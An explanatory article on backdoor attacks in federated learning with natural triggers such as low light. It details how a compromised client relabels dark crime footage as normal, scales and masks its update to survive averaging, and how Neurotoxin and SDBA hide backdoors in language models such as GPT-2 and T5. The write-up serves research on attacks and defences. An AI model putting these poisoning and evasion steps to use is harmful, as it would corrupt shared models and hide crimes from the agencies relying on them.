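# Backdoor attacks on federated learning that use natural scene conditions as triggers

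## How can one participant plant a backdoor in a model trained by many?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into the next version of the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with mobile phones in mind, since their photos and messages are useful training data but often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among early uses of the method, along with proposals for hospitals, reinsurers and drug companies.

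An attacker who takes over one client can use its contributions to the shared model to train in a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers in the research literature have mostly used artificial triggers, such as a pattern of pixels pasted onto the image, but a trigger can also be something that ordinary footage already contains. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agencies that jointly train a model to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video, one of which trains the model to miss these events when the scene is dark. Whether one client out of four, or one out of a million, can plant a backdoor depends largely on how the server combines what the clients send.

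### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 for a model trained on phones. At the start of each round, the server selects clients to take part and sends them the current model, essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data, which changes the parameters slightly, and sends back the change, called its update. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

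The formula for combining updates is called the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg, and it remains the most widely used rule according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. It is an average in which clients with more data count for more:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model as client k has retrained it, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, n is the total across the clients in the round, and wₜ₊₁ is the new shared model. Adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model gives the same answer. Suppose that three clients hold 100 examples between them and that one parameter of the shared model currently stands at 2.0:

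| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 20 | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 |

The last column sums to +0.24, so the parameter moves to 2.24. The server does the same for each of the millions of other parameters in a modern network.

Client B pulled in the opposite direction from the other two, but that isn't suspicious, because honest updates differ when clients' datasets differ in kind. One person's photos are not a fair sample of everyone's, and an agency that polices roads films different incidents from one that guards shops. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduced FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's local training that grows with the squared distance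 between the client's model and the shared one. Li and colleagues designed it to keep training stable on non-IID data and on devices of unequal speed, not as a defence against attacks, and a compromised client that controls its own training can leave the penalty out.

### What the server cannot check

Federated learning is designed so that the server receives clients' updates but has no access to their data, their labels or the way they trained. An update computed from burglaries labelled "normal" therefore arrives in the same form as any other update, a list of small positive and negative numbers.

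A server could still compare the updates and look for outliers. Non-IID data makes this hard because honest updates already differ widely from one another. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a federated server should accept updates that look strange, since learning from unusual data is the reason for having many clients.

In some systems the server cannot make this comparison. An update can leak information about the data used to compute it. In some language models, for instance, the parameters that changed show which words a person typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the protocol's simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which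 one client adds to its message and the other subtracts.

Each of the three clients above multiplies its update by its number of examples, which gives 20 for A, −6 for B and 10 for C. A and B then agree on the number 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 6. A sends 20 + 7 + 3 = 30, B sends −6 − 7 + 6 = −7, and C sends 10 − 3 − 6 = 1. The server adds these to get 24, then divides by the 100 examples to get the correct +0.24, though none of the three messages matches the client's real figure. The real protocol draws its random numbers from a fixed range and wraps the sums around at the end of it, so that each message on its own looks random. Further steps deal with clients that drop out halfway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this weakens security, because the server can no longer tell that a malicious update is in the sum, or who sent it.

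More recent systems move the training from phones to the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a design in which phones upload encrypted data and the training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the server's hardware that hides the data from the server's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a production deployment of such a system, which can run arbitrary Python training code. A client in such a system seems unable to tamper with a model update, because it supplies examples and does not compute the update itself. It could still supply mislabelled examples, and the operator would be no better able to notice them.

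### Measuring a backdoor

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model otherwise works. Standard definitions, such as those in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), therefore use two measurements, one of ordinary behaviour and one of behaviour under the trigger. A third measurement is necessary when the trigger is natural.

In an invented example, a model that labels surveillance clips "normal" or "anomalous" has a backdoor triggered by low light. It labels 170 of 200 ordinary test clips correctly, so its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it classifies correctly, is 85%. If it scored about the same before the attack, this result gives no reason to suspect a backdoor. The model also labels 60 of 100 clips of crimes filmed in low light "normal", so its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants, is 60%. Kaur and colleagues call this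 rate backdoor accuracy.

Some of the 60 errors would have happened without the attack, because dark footage is hard to interpret. An unattacked model might label 25 of the same 100 clips "normal". This 25% is the baseline error, the share of triggered inputs that an unattacked model gets wrong in the same way. In this example, the attack raised the error by 35 percentage points.

For artificial triggers, the baseline rarely matters. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a model with no backdoor gave the attacker's label to about 10% of images with a trigger pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Random guessing would give the same rates. Low light may produce a higher baseline because it removes information that the model needs. The baseline also depends on the number of labels. With only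 two labels, a model that guesses at random on dark clips of crimes calls half of them normal. An attack success rate for a natural trigger is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline measured on the same clips.

### Getting past the average

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the data by changing labels or adding examples on the compromised client, whose unmodified software then computes the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the client and alters the update directly. Data poisoning needs less access but is weaker, because the update must be one that training on some dataset could produce.

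Averaging weakens the data poisoner's backdoor. Suppose client C in the example trains a backdoored model with the parameter at 3.0, an update of +1.0. C's weight is 0.2, so its update adds only 0.2 to the shared parameter. A and B together add 0.14, which brings the parameter to 2.34, well short of 3.0. In later rounds, the honest clients keep training without the backdoor, and their updates erase it from the shared model.

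Model replacement, the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, undoes the dilution in advance. C knows that the server will multiply its update by 0.2, so it multiplies the update by 5 before sending it:

2.0 + 0.14 + 0.2 × (5 × 1.0) = 3.14

The shared parameter is now close to the attacker's 3.0. The remaining 0.14 comes from A and B, and it shrinks late in training because the honest updates increasingly cancel out. The shared model is now in effect the attacker's model. If the attacker also trained on correctly labelled examples, the shared model performs as well as before on everything else.

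Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model across 100 clients, ten of which the server picked at random each round. Their backdoor made the model label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. They called this kind of backdoor semantic because it responds to the content of an unaltered picture. The server moved the shared model only a small way each round, so the attacker had to multiply its update by 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy, though the rate then gradually declined. Data poisoning by a single client in a single round failed. When the attacker controlled several clients and could attack repeatedly, this method achieved as much with 1% of clients as data poisoning did with 20%. The conditions favoured the attacker, since only its clients held pictures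 of the trigger cars.

Any server that can inspect updates will easily notice one scaled to a hundred times its natural size, and many robust aggregation rules discard or shrink such outliers. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic because it assumes a stronger attacker. It describes a gradual alternative in which malicious clients submit moderately poisoned updates over many rounds. It adds that a client acting alone must poison more heavily, which makes detection easier, and that its backdoor may still fade. Kaur and colleagues nevertheless used a single malicious client. Their attack combines both kinds of poisoning, with false labels in the data and an altered update, and multiplies the update by only 1.5.

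### Four agencies or a million phones

A factor of 1.5 has a large effect with four agencies because the attacker's share in each round is large. It would achieve almost nothing on a network of phones, where that share is far smaller.

When organisations train a model together, there are usually between 2 and 100 of them, and all can take part in every round. The four clients of Kaur and colleagues hold 582, 441, 349 and 148 videos. FedAvg weights clients by how much data they hold, so the largest has a weight of 582/1,520, or 38%, in every round. If that client is the attacker and multiplies its update by 1.5, 57% of the change it wants goes into the shared model. The smallest client has a weight of just under 10% and would have to multiply its update by about ten to replace the model outright.

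For phones, Avent and colleagues put typical populations at a million to ten billion devices, from which the server samples 50 to 5,000 per round. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Many earlier studies assumed 25%, which for Gboard, with roughly a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. If an attacker controls 100 of a million phones and the server samples 1,000 per round, a malicious phone is selected in about one round in ten. If all phones hold equal amounts of data, that phone's weight is 0.001, so it would have to scale its update a thousandfold to replace the model.

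Shejwalkar and colleagues nonetheless consider the organisations fairly safe. In their experiments, data poisoning had no effect on federations of this kind, even under plain averaging, and they think model poisoning is unlikely where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. The experiments do not show whether backdoors would fail too, because they tested attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor is meant to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. The point about contracts is stronger, but it concerns how often an attacker will get into a bank or a police force, not what the attacker can do once inside. Kaur and colleagues assume that an attacker has broken into the largest of the four agencies, whose updates FedAvg dilutes least.

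## What counts as a contextual trigger?

A patch trigger is a change that an attacker makes to an image. A contextual trigger is a property that an unaltered image already has. Let f be the backdoored model, y* the label the attacker wants, and T the operation that pastes a coloured square into the corner of an image x. A patch backdoor aims for

f(T(x)) = y* for almost any x.

Low light involves no such operation. It involves a yes-or-no condition c, where c(x) = 1 if the scene in x is dark and c(x) = 0 if it is not, and the backdoor aims for

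f(x) = y* whenever c(x) = 1.

Kaur and colleagues define their low-light trigger with an indicator of this kind. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases with one formula, in which the attacker applies a function to each poisoned input, and the function may leave the input unchanged. In that case, the trigger lies entirely in the attacker's choice of which images to mislabel.

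*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that every patch also defines a condition, because any image can be checked for the patch. But not every condition defines a change that can be applied to an existing image. For example, no function turns footage of a burglary at noon into footage of the same burglary at midnight, though software can imitate the effect.

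The type of trigger affects how researchers can measure a backdoor. With a patch, they can classify the same images with and without it and attribute any change to the patch. With a contextual trigger such as darkness, the dark and bright clips usually show different events, so a gap in accuracy could come from the darkness, the events or the backdoor. Researchers therefore have to compare the result with the baseline error.

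### Semantic backdoors

The idea of a trigger that nobody adds to the image goes back to the semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker can choose a feature that only the attacker can supply, such as a unique hat, or one that occurs naturally, such as the colour of a car. If the trigger is a green car, any green car sets off the backdoor, even one the attacker doesn't know exists. Similarly, their backdoored language model suggests the attacker's word to any user who types the beginning of a certain sentence.

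"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested three image features as triggers in pictures of cars. Two of them, green paint and racing stripes, belong to the car. The third, a wall with vertical stripes behind the car, is closer to a scene condition because it is not part of the object that the model has to classify. The evidence that the wall works as a trigger is thin because CIFAR-10 contains only 12 such pictures. The attacker trained on nine of them, and the success rate comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three.

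Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors "strictly more powerful" than pixel patterns. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern has to tamper with both the training and the image to be misread. Anyone who can alter that image, they argue, could leave the training alone and use an adversarial example, an input changed just enough to fool an ordinary model. A semantic backdoor requires tampering only during training. They imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker has no access to the cars' cameras, so without a backdoor they would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would affect every car that runs the model.

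The comparison with adversarial examples is open to doubt, because an attacker who tampers with both training and the input can achieve something that tampering with the input alone cannot. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even where honest training would guarantee a model without adversarial examples. The change to the input that triggers the backdoor can also be far smaller than the one a naturally occurring adversarial example needs.

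"Strictly" is also too strong, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that a pixel pattern works on any image, while their green-car backdoor can only make the model label green cars as birds. A patch also gives the attacker more control. Darkness triggers a low-light backdoor for everyone, so an attacker who plants one to hide a single burglary also hides other people's burglaries after dark, and each missed crime is a chance for someone to notice the fault. The backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* avoid this because only someone with a secret key can trigger them.

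A natural trigger is better for the billboard attacker, who wants the fault to appear everywhere. A burglar who wants it to appear once would not need to tamper with the camera feed, but the trigger would also cause the fault many times when the burglar doesn't want it.

### Sunglasses, bandanas and earrings

The first large test of real objects as triggers used centralised training. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects on or near their faces: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 of these showed one of the objects. Their attacker could add mislabelled photographs to a face-recognition model's training data but had no other control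 over the training.

When a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, six of the seven objects worked well as triggers on all three neural networks tested. Attack success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, except for white tape on one network, at 81%. For models without a backdoor the rate was about 10%, as expected with ten people to choose from. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. That is fair for one network, where accuracy stayed at 98% or above with these six objects, but on the other two some objects lowered clean accuracy from 99% or 100% to about 90%.

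Earrings did worse, with success rates of 58% to 85% and a larger loss of clean accuracy. The problem was their location, because a face-recognition model relies mostly on the middle of the face. The tattoos were about as small, so size doesn't explain the difference. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on one network rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%. A natural trigger therefore has to affect something the model already uses. Low light probably does this more easily than earrings, because it changes the whole frame.

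In one experiment, the attacker could poison the photographs of only 10 out of 75 people, but the attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time with five of the six working objects. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop attacks that used the larger objects, sunglasses and bandanas.

Wenger and colleagues then tried four defences designed for digital patterns, and none reliably detected the objects. One defence is meant to detect poisoned photographs by which artificial neurons they activate, on the assumption that a trigger activates different neurons from a clean image. But real objects activated many of the same neurons as clean images did. Wenger and colleagues suggest that this is because a model may already have learned to represent things like sunglasses from clean photographs, whereas it would not have learned to represent an artificial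 pattern.

### From a patch to a scene

Sunglasses are a trigger that a person puts on. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) moved closer to scene conditions in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* by using objects already in existing photographs. They searched two public image collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans, chairs and chain-link fences. They changed only the labels, so a guitar photographed with jeans, for example, received the attacker's label. On one collection, models trained on this data gave that label to 68% of images with the trigger, compared with 0% for models without a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%.

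Triggers such as "man" and "human hand" were left out because they are so common in photographs that they would activate the backdoor by accident. Low light and crowds are also too common, unless the attacker wants the fault to appear often.

The 0% baseline is also unlikely to hold for low light, which, unlike jeans, can make a guitar hard to recognise. The table shows the range of triggers.

| Trigger | Kind | How it gets into the image | Who can set off the backdoor |
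|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square in a corner | Patch | Someone edits the image | Anyone who can edit the image and knows the pattern |
| Hat that only the attacker owns | Object | The attacker wears it | The attacker |
| Sunglasses | Object | Someone wears them | Anyone who wears them |
| Striped wall behind a car | Object, in the background | Someone parks in front of it | Anyone who parks there |
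| Low light | Contextual | Night falls, or someone switches off a lamp | Anyone filmed in the dark |

The distinction between objects and context is not sharp. Each person in a crowd is an object in the scene, but no particular person has to be there for the crowd to act as a trigger. The trigger depends on how many people the camera sees, which is a property of the whole scene.

### Hard cases

Sunglasses that an attacker adds with an image editor count as an object trigger rather than a patch. Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs with digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas, then tested them on photographs of people wearing real ones. The real objects set off the backdoor about as often as the inserted ones did. Although the training photographs were edited, the models had learned a condition that unedited photographs can meet.

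The same test would settle other cases. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats, without changing the labels, which made a model more likely to classify an image as a cat when they added a hat to it. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) cut real objects such as motorcycles out of street scenes and pasted them into others. If a motorcycle that was really in the scene also sets off the backdoor, the trigger is an object. If only pasted motorcycles do, the model has learned the traces of the pasting, and the trigger is in effect a motorcycle-shaped patch. Abbasi and colleagues call their attack contextual because it imitates an object's usual surroundings in the labels of nearby pixels, not because the trigger is a condition of the whole scene.

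A photograph darkened by software raises a similar problem. Halving the brightness of every pixel is an operation that the attacker can apply to any image, like adding a patch. The result counts as low light if c means that the average brightness is below some threshold, but not if c means that the camera filmed at night. Real night footage also contains headlights, deep shadows and camera noise, which dimming a daytime picture does not reproduce. A high success rate on darkened photographs is therefore weak evidence that the attack works in real darkness until someone repeats the test on real dark footage.

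A real scene at dusk is natural, but it may be unclear whether it contains the trigger, because brightness changes gradually while c must switch from 0 to 1 at some threshold. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, c is 1 for clips with an average below 60, and a clip of a robbery averages 65. If the backdoored model calls the robbery normal, the error lowers clean accuracy and adds nothing to the attack success rate, even if the backdoor caused it. The choice of threshold can therefore change how strong and how stealthy the same attack appears.

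Low light is still a contextual trigger when an intruder causes it by switching off a light. The intruder changes the scene without altering the recording, so the model receives the same kind of input as on any other dark night. The distinction that Bagdasaryan and colleagues drew between natural and attacker-supplied features therefore does not always sort triggers into two groups, since the same trigger can arise in both ways. Switching off the light gives the intruder some of the control that a patch offers, because they can choose when to activate the backdoor, but they still cannot stop it from activating at other times.

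### Subpopulation poisoning

An attack without an added trigger already had another name by the time Kaur and colleagues studied low light. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, described an attacker who ruins a model's accuracy on one natural subgroup of the data and leaves the rest alone. The attacker picks the subgroup with a filter function F, which equals 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, and adds mislabelled members to the training data. Mathematically, F is the same kind of function as c. Jagielski and colleagues measure the result with two quantities:

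target damage = error after poisoning − error without poisoning, where F(x) = 1

collateral damage = error after poisoning − error without poisoning, where F(x) = 0

In the invented surveillance example from the previous section, the target damage is the 35 percentage points that the attack added to the baseline error. Unlike the attack success rate, this measure accounts for the baseline error. The robbery at dusk would count as collateral damage, and Jagielski and colleagues warn that such damage grows if the subgroup is hard to separate from the rest of the data.

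Subtracting the baseline also matters because ordinary training can produce similar faults without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 backdoor-like weaknesses in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet. A model that misses crimes in the dark may likewise have learned to do so from poor data that no one had tampered with.

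Subpopulation attacks can work with few poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues used 126 mislabelled images to raise the error rate on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy on the rest of the data stayed close to the clean model's. On a gender classifier for photographs of faces, 29 images raised the error on one subgroup by 50%. Both figures come from vulnerable subgroups, however. In another test on faces, the attacker chose subgroups by annotated attributes and added one poisoned image for each member of the subgroup. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup but by only 8.6 points across the ten worst-hit.

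The choice of subgroup also mattered on CIFAR-10. When Jagielski and colleagues grouped similar images by a trained network's representations instead of by raw pixels, target damage in the five worst-hit groups rose from 19 to 33 points. Together with the failure of earrings, this suggests that the same scene condition could be a good trigger for one model and a poor one for another, depending on what each model has learned to distinguish.

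Jagielski and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors by saying that a backdoor attacker modifies the test input. By that definition, the low-light attack is not a backdoor. They consider the green-car attack related to their own, but object that it targeted particular pictures and was never tested on unseen green cars. This is slightly unfair, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues did hold back three pictures, but three are too few to show that a backdoor works on green cars in general.

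The other differences are small. A backdoor attacker usually wants a particular wrong label, whereas Jagielski and colleagues count any error. They note that their definition is easy to adapt. With only two labels the difference disappears, because the only wrong label for a crime is "normal". Their attacker can only add data, while an attacker in federated learning can also alter the model update. That extra ability changes how the fault gets into the model and perhaps how long it lasts, but not which inputs the model gets wrong.

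In terms of the finished model's behavior, a contextual backdoor is therefore a subpopulation attack with a chosen label. The difference is that people can choose when to meet the trigger condition. A burglar who knows about a low-light backdoor can wait until dark or switch off a lamp, whereas people cannot change their age to exploit a gender classifier that fails on a particular age group.

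## How does a compromised client turn low light into a trigger?

Kaur and colleagues give their attacker control of a single agency. The attacker can change that agency's labels, alter its training and edit the update before sending it. It also knows the model's architecture and the training settings that all four agencies share. It cannot tamper with the server or the aggregation rule, and it never sees the other agencies' videos.

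The attacker chooses a scene condition, relabels the videos of crimes and accidents that show it, and trains on them along with the agency's other videos. It then removes most of the resulting update, scales up the rest, and sends it to the server. The false labels create the backdoor, and editing the update is meant to help the backdoor survive averaging and later training.

### Changing the labels

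Kaur and colleagues list low light, indoor settings and crowds as candidate conditions, but they give no rule for choosing among them and test only low light. As before, let c(x) = 1 if video x shows the condition and 0 otherwise. A label of 1 means that a video is anomalous, and 0 means normal. The attacker wants the shared model f to give f(x) = 0 for every anomalous video with c(x) = 1.

Let D be the compromised client's videos with their true labels. The attacker takes the anomalous videos filmed in low light and relabels them as normal:

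B = {(x, 0) | (x, 1) ∈ D and c(x) = 1}

It then trains on

A = R ∪ B,

where R is the rest of the client's videos, with their correct labels. No frame of any video changes.

Training on B alone would teach the model to call everything normal. R prevents this because it contains well-lit crimes labeled "anomalous", so the model can fit all the labels only by treating dark footage differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mixed their data for the same reason, with 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64. R also contains uneventful dark videos. Every dark video in A is therefore labeled "normal", and "dark means normal" is an easier rule to learn than any rule about the crimes themselves.

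Kaur and colleagues first pass each video through I3D, a network already trained to recognise actions, which turns it into a list of 1,024 numbers. The agencies train the shared model on these lists rather than on the frames. Low light can therefore act as a trigger only if it affects the numbers, and it might affect them little because I3D was trained to recognise actions. Each list describes a whole video, so a video that turns dark halfway through does not clearly belong in either B or R.

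### Editing the update

The client starts from the current shared model, wₜ, and training on A turns it into w′. Kaur and colleagues define the update as the old parameters minus the new ones:

Δ = wₜ − w′

This reverses the convention used so far, so the server subtracts the update instead of adding it. The reversed sign makes the update behave like a gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the model's error would grow if each parameter rose slightly. Training lowers the error by moving the parameters against the gradient. If g is the gradient and η is the step size, one step gives w′ = wₜ − ηg, so Δ = ηg.

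The attacker sends an edited version:

Δ* = s · (M ⊙ Δ)

The mask M has one entry, either zero or one, for each parameter. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so a zero erases a change and a one keeps it. The mask keeps changes only for the share k of parameters that change least. Kaur and colleagues tried five values of k, from 5% to 25%. The scale factor s is 1.5.

In an invented model with four parameters, k = 25% keeps one of them. Suppose it is parameter 3:

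| Parameter | wₜ | w′ | Δ | M | Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

FedAvg gives the compromised client a weight of 0.383. If the honest clients don't change parameter 3, the server subtracts 0.383 × (−0.45), or −0.172, from it, which raises it from 0.50 to 0.672. That is 57% of the way to the attacker's value of 0.80.

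The scale factor partly makes up for the dilution. Fully replacing the parameter would take a factor of 1/0.383, or about 2.6. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors too small for full replacement still gave a high attack success rate and kept the attacker's model closer to the shared one.

The largest agency's zeros on parameters 1, 2 and 4 also act as votes for no change, so the shared model learns those parameters only from the other three agencies. In a round with an attack, the federation therefore loses most of what it could have learned from the largest agency's correctly labelled videos.

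### Why rarely changed parameters preserve a backdoor

The idea of hiding a backdoor in parameters that honest clients barely update comes from *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022). *Neurotoxin* builds on the fact that honest clients gradually overwrite a backdoor once the attacker leaves, which can happen in any parameter that their own task also uses.

Most of the size of honest clients' combined update usually comes from a small number of parameters. Neurotoxin identifies the parameters that changed most in the previous round, on the assumption that the same ones will change most in the next. During the attacker's local training, it sets the gradient for these parameters to zero at every step. The backdoor can then form only in the other parameters, where honest clients are less likely to overwrite it.

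Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten language and image tasks. In the main one, 8,000 simulated devices trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The server picked ten devices per round, and the attacker controlled one of them in each round it attacked. The main measure was the backdoor's lifespan, which is how many rounds the attack success rate stayed above 50% after the attacker left.

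Masking raised the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 123 with a three-word trigger, and from 32 to 122 with a single common word. The gain was larger for common triggers because an unmasked attack on a common word changes parameters that honest devices also change often. When only one of the 100 devices the server picked each round was malicious, masking raised the lifespan from 56 rounds to 154. Across most tasks, masked backdoors lasted two to five times as long as unmasked ones, and masking reduced clean accuracy no more than the unmasked attack did.

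Kaur and colleagues say their natural triggers depart from earlier attacks, which they describe as typically using pixel patterns or inserted words. That description fits Neurotoxin's language tests but not its image tests, in which Zhang and colleagues mislabelled unaltered pictures, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". STAIN-FL is new in combining masking with a condition of the whole scene, and in testing that combination on surveillance video.

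A backdoor in quiet parameters is more sensitive to noise. When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the unmasked attack's fell from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin still lasted about three times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise affects the unmasked attack less because honest updates already disturb the parameters it uses.

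Masking slows the forgetting but does not stop it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a test on non-IID CIFAR-10 data in which malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The server used FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Neurotoxin's success rate gradually declined, while a newer attack's stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds. The test was meant to show the newer attack's advantage, but Neurotoxin's own results also show its backdoors fading.

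### Masking whole layers

*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds a second mask to Neurotoxin's. The attack puts the backdoor in only a few of the neural network's layers and leaves the others unchanged, which is meant to make the update harder to detect. Within the chosen layers, it can also mask the parameters with the largest gradients.

The best mask varied widely across models and layers. In an LSTM, an older kind of language model, the backdoor worked best in two layers together. It was easy to insert in one layer but soon faded there, while the other layer, which carries context from word to word, helped it last. Masking 80% of the parameters in the first layer made the backdoor last longest, but any masking in the context layer made it fade sooner. In GPT-2, a larger and more modern model, the best choice was a single type of layer with no masking inside it. For T5, masking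 10% of certain layers worked best.

Without defences, the LSTM backdoor lasted 166 rounds, compared with 118 for Neurotoxin and 36 for an attack with no mask. But Choe and colleagues counted a backdoor as active until its success rate fell to 3%, a rate that would be of little use to most attackers. The results are less impressive with a threshold of 50%. Under FLAME, their backdoor stayed above 50% for 62 rounds and Neurotoxin's for 55, and when the server added weak noise both lasted 25. The advantage was larger when the server only limited the size of updates (107 rounds against 61) and on GPT-2 without defences (565 against 391).

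Later papers disagree about whether Neurotoxin is hard to detect. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes it as stealthier than attacks that change every parameter and harder to catch with defences that look for updates of unusual size or direction. Choe and colleagues say that it lacks stealth. Its success rate never passed 3% when their server both limited the size of updates and kept only those that lay close together. They did not report results for an unmasked attack under the same defences, so their result does not show whether masking made Neurotoxin easier or harder to catch.

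A mask can also be easy to notice, because it fills an update with exact zeros. Choe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that honest clients also send many values near zero once a model has nearly finished training, and that an attacker could disguise the zeros with some extra computation. The problem is worse for STAIN-FL, whose mask erases 75% to 95% of the update.

### A much harsher mask

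In Neurotoxin and SDBA, k is the share of parameters that the attacker gives up, but in STAIN-FL it is the share that the attacker keeps.

| Attack | What the mask erases | When | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Parameters that changed most in the previous round | At every training step | A few percent at most works best |
| SDBA | Whole layers, then the parameters with the largest gradients in the layers that remain | During training | From none to 80% of a chosen layer |
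| STAIN-FL | All but the least-updated parameters | Once, after training | 75% to 95% of the model |

The Neurotoxin paper's wording may have contributed to the reversal. Zhang and colleagues define the forbidden parameters as the top k% but call the permitted ones the "bottom-k%", which would make both groups the same size. In their experiments, enlarging the forbidden group left the attacker fewer useful parameters to train and shortened the backdoor's lifespan.

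The timing of the mask matters too, because erasing most of a finished update could damage the backdoor the mask is supposed to protect. Suppose a backdoor works once two parameters have risen by a total of 1.0, and training without a mask would raise each by 0.5. If the attacker freezes the busier parameter from the start, as in Neurotoxin, training can raise the other by the full 1.0. If the attacker trains both and then erases the change to the busier one, as in STAIN-FL, only 0.5 is left, and scaling by 1.5 brings this to just 0.75.

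How much the mask weakens the backdoor depends on what "least-updated" means, which Kaur and colleagues do not define. They intend the mask to pick parameters that honest clients are unlikely to overwrite, which suggests a measure like Neurotoxin's, based on recent changes to the shared model. With only four clients, however, the attacker causes a large part of those changes. A parameter it altered in one round would count as heavily updated in the next, and the mask might then avoid that parameter. If "least-updated" instead refers to the attacker's own update, the mask keeps the parameters that changed least in training on the false labels and discards most of the backdoor.

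All 20 configurations that Kaur and colleagues tested use a mask, so any persistence they found could come from the mask, the false labels or the size of the compromised client. Testing an attack without a mask would show whether masking helped at all.

### A faster learning rate

STAIN-FL also doubles the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues recommend that the rate be "decreased, not boosted". A network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to forget the first (catastrophic forgetting), so the shared model tends to forget the backdoor when honest clients resume training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think a boosted rate makes this worse, so that an attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor.

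Their own attacker took smaller steps and more of them. On CIFAR-10 it started at half the honest clients' learning rate, cut the rate tenfold every two passes through its data, and made six passes instead of two. For word prediction it used a tenth of the honest learning rate. Small steps keep the backdoored model close to the current shared one. However, on CIFAR-10 the backdoor's success rate dipped soon after the attack, because honest clients' larger steps first moved the shared model away from the backdoor. The success rate later recovered. A higher learning rate avoids the dip but produces a more conspicuous update.

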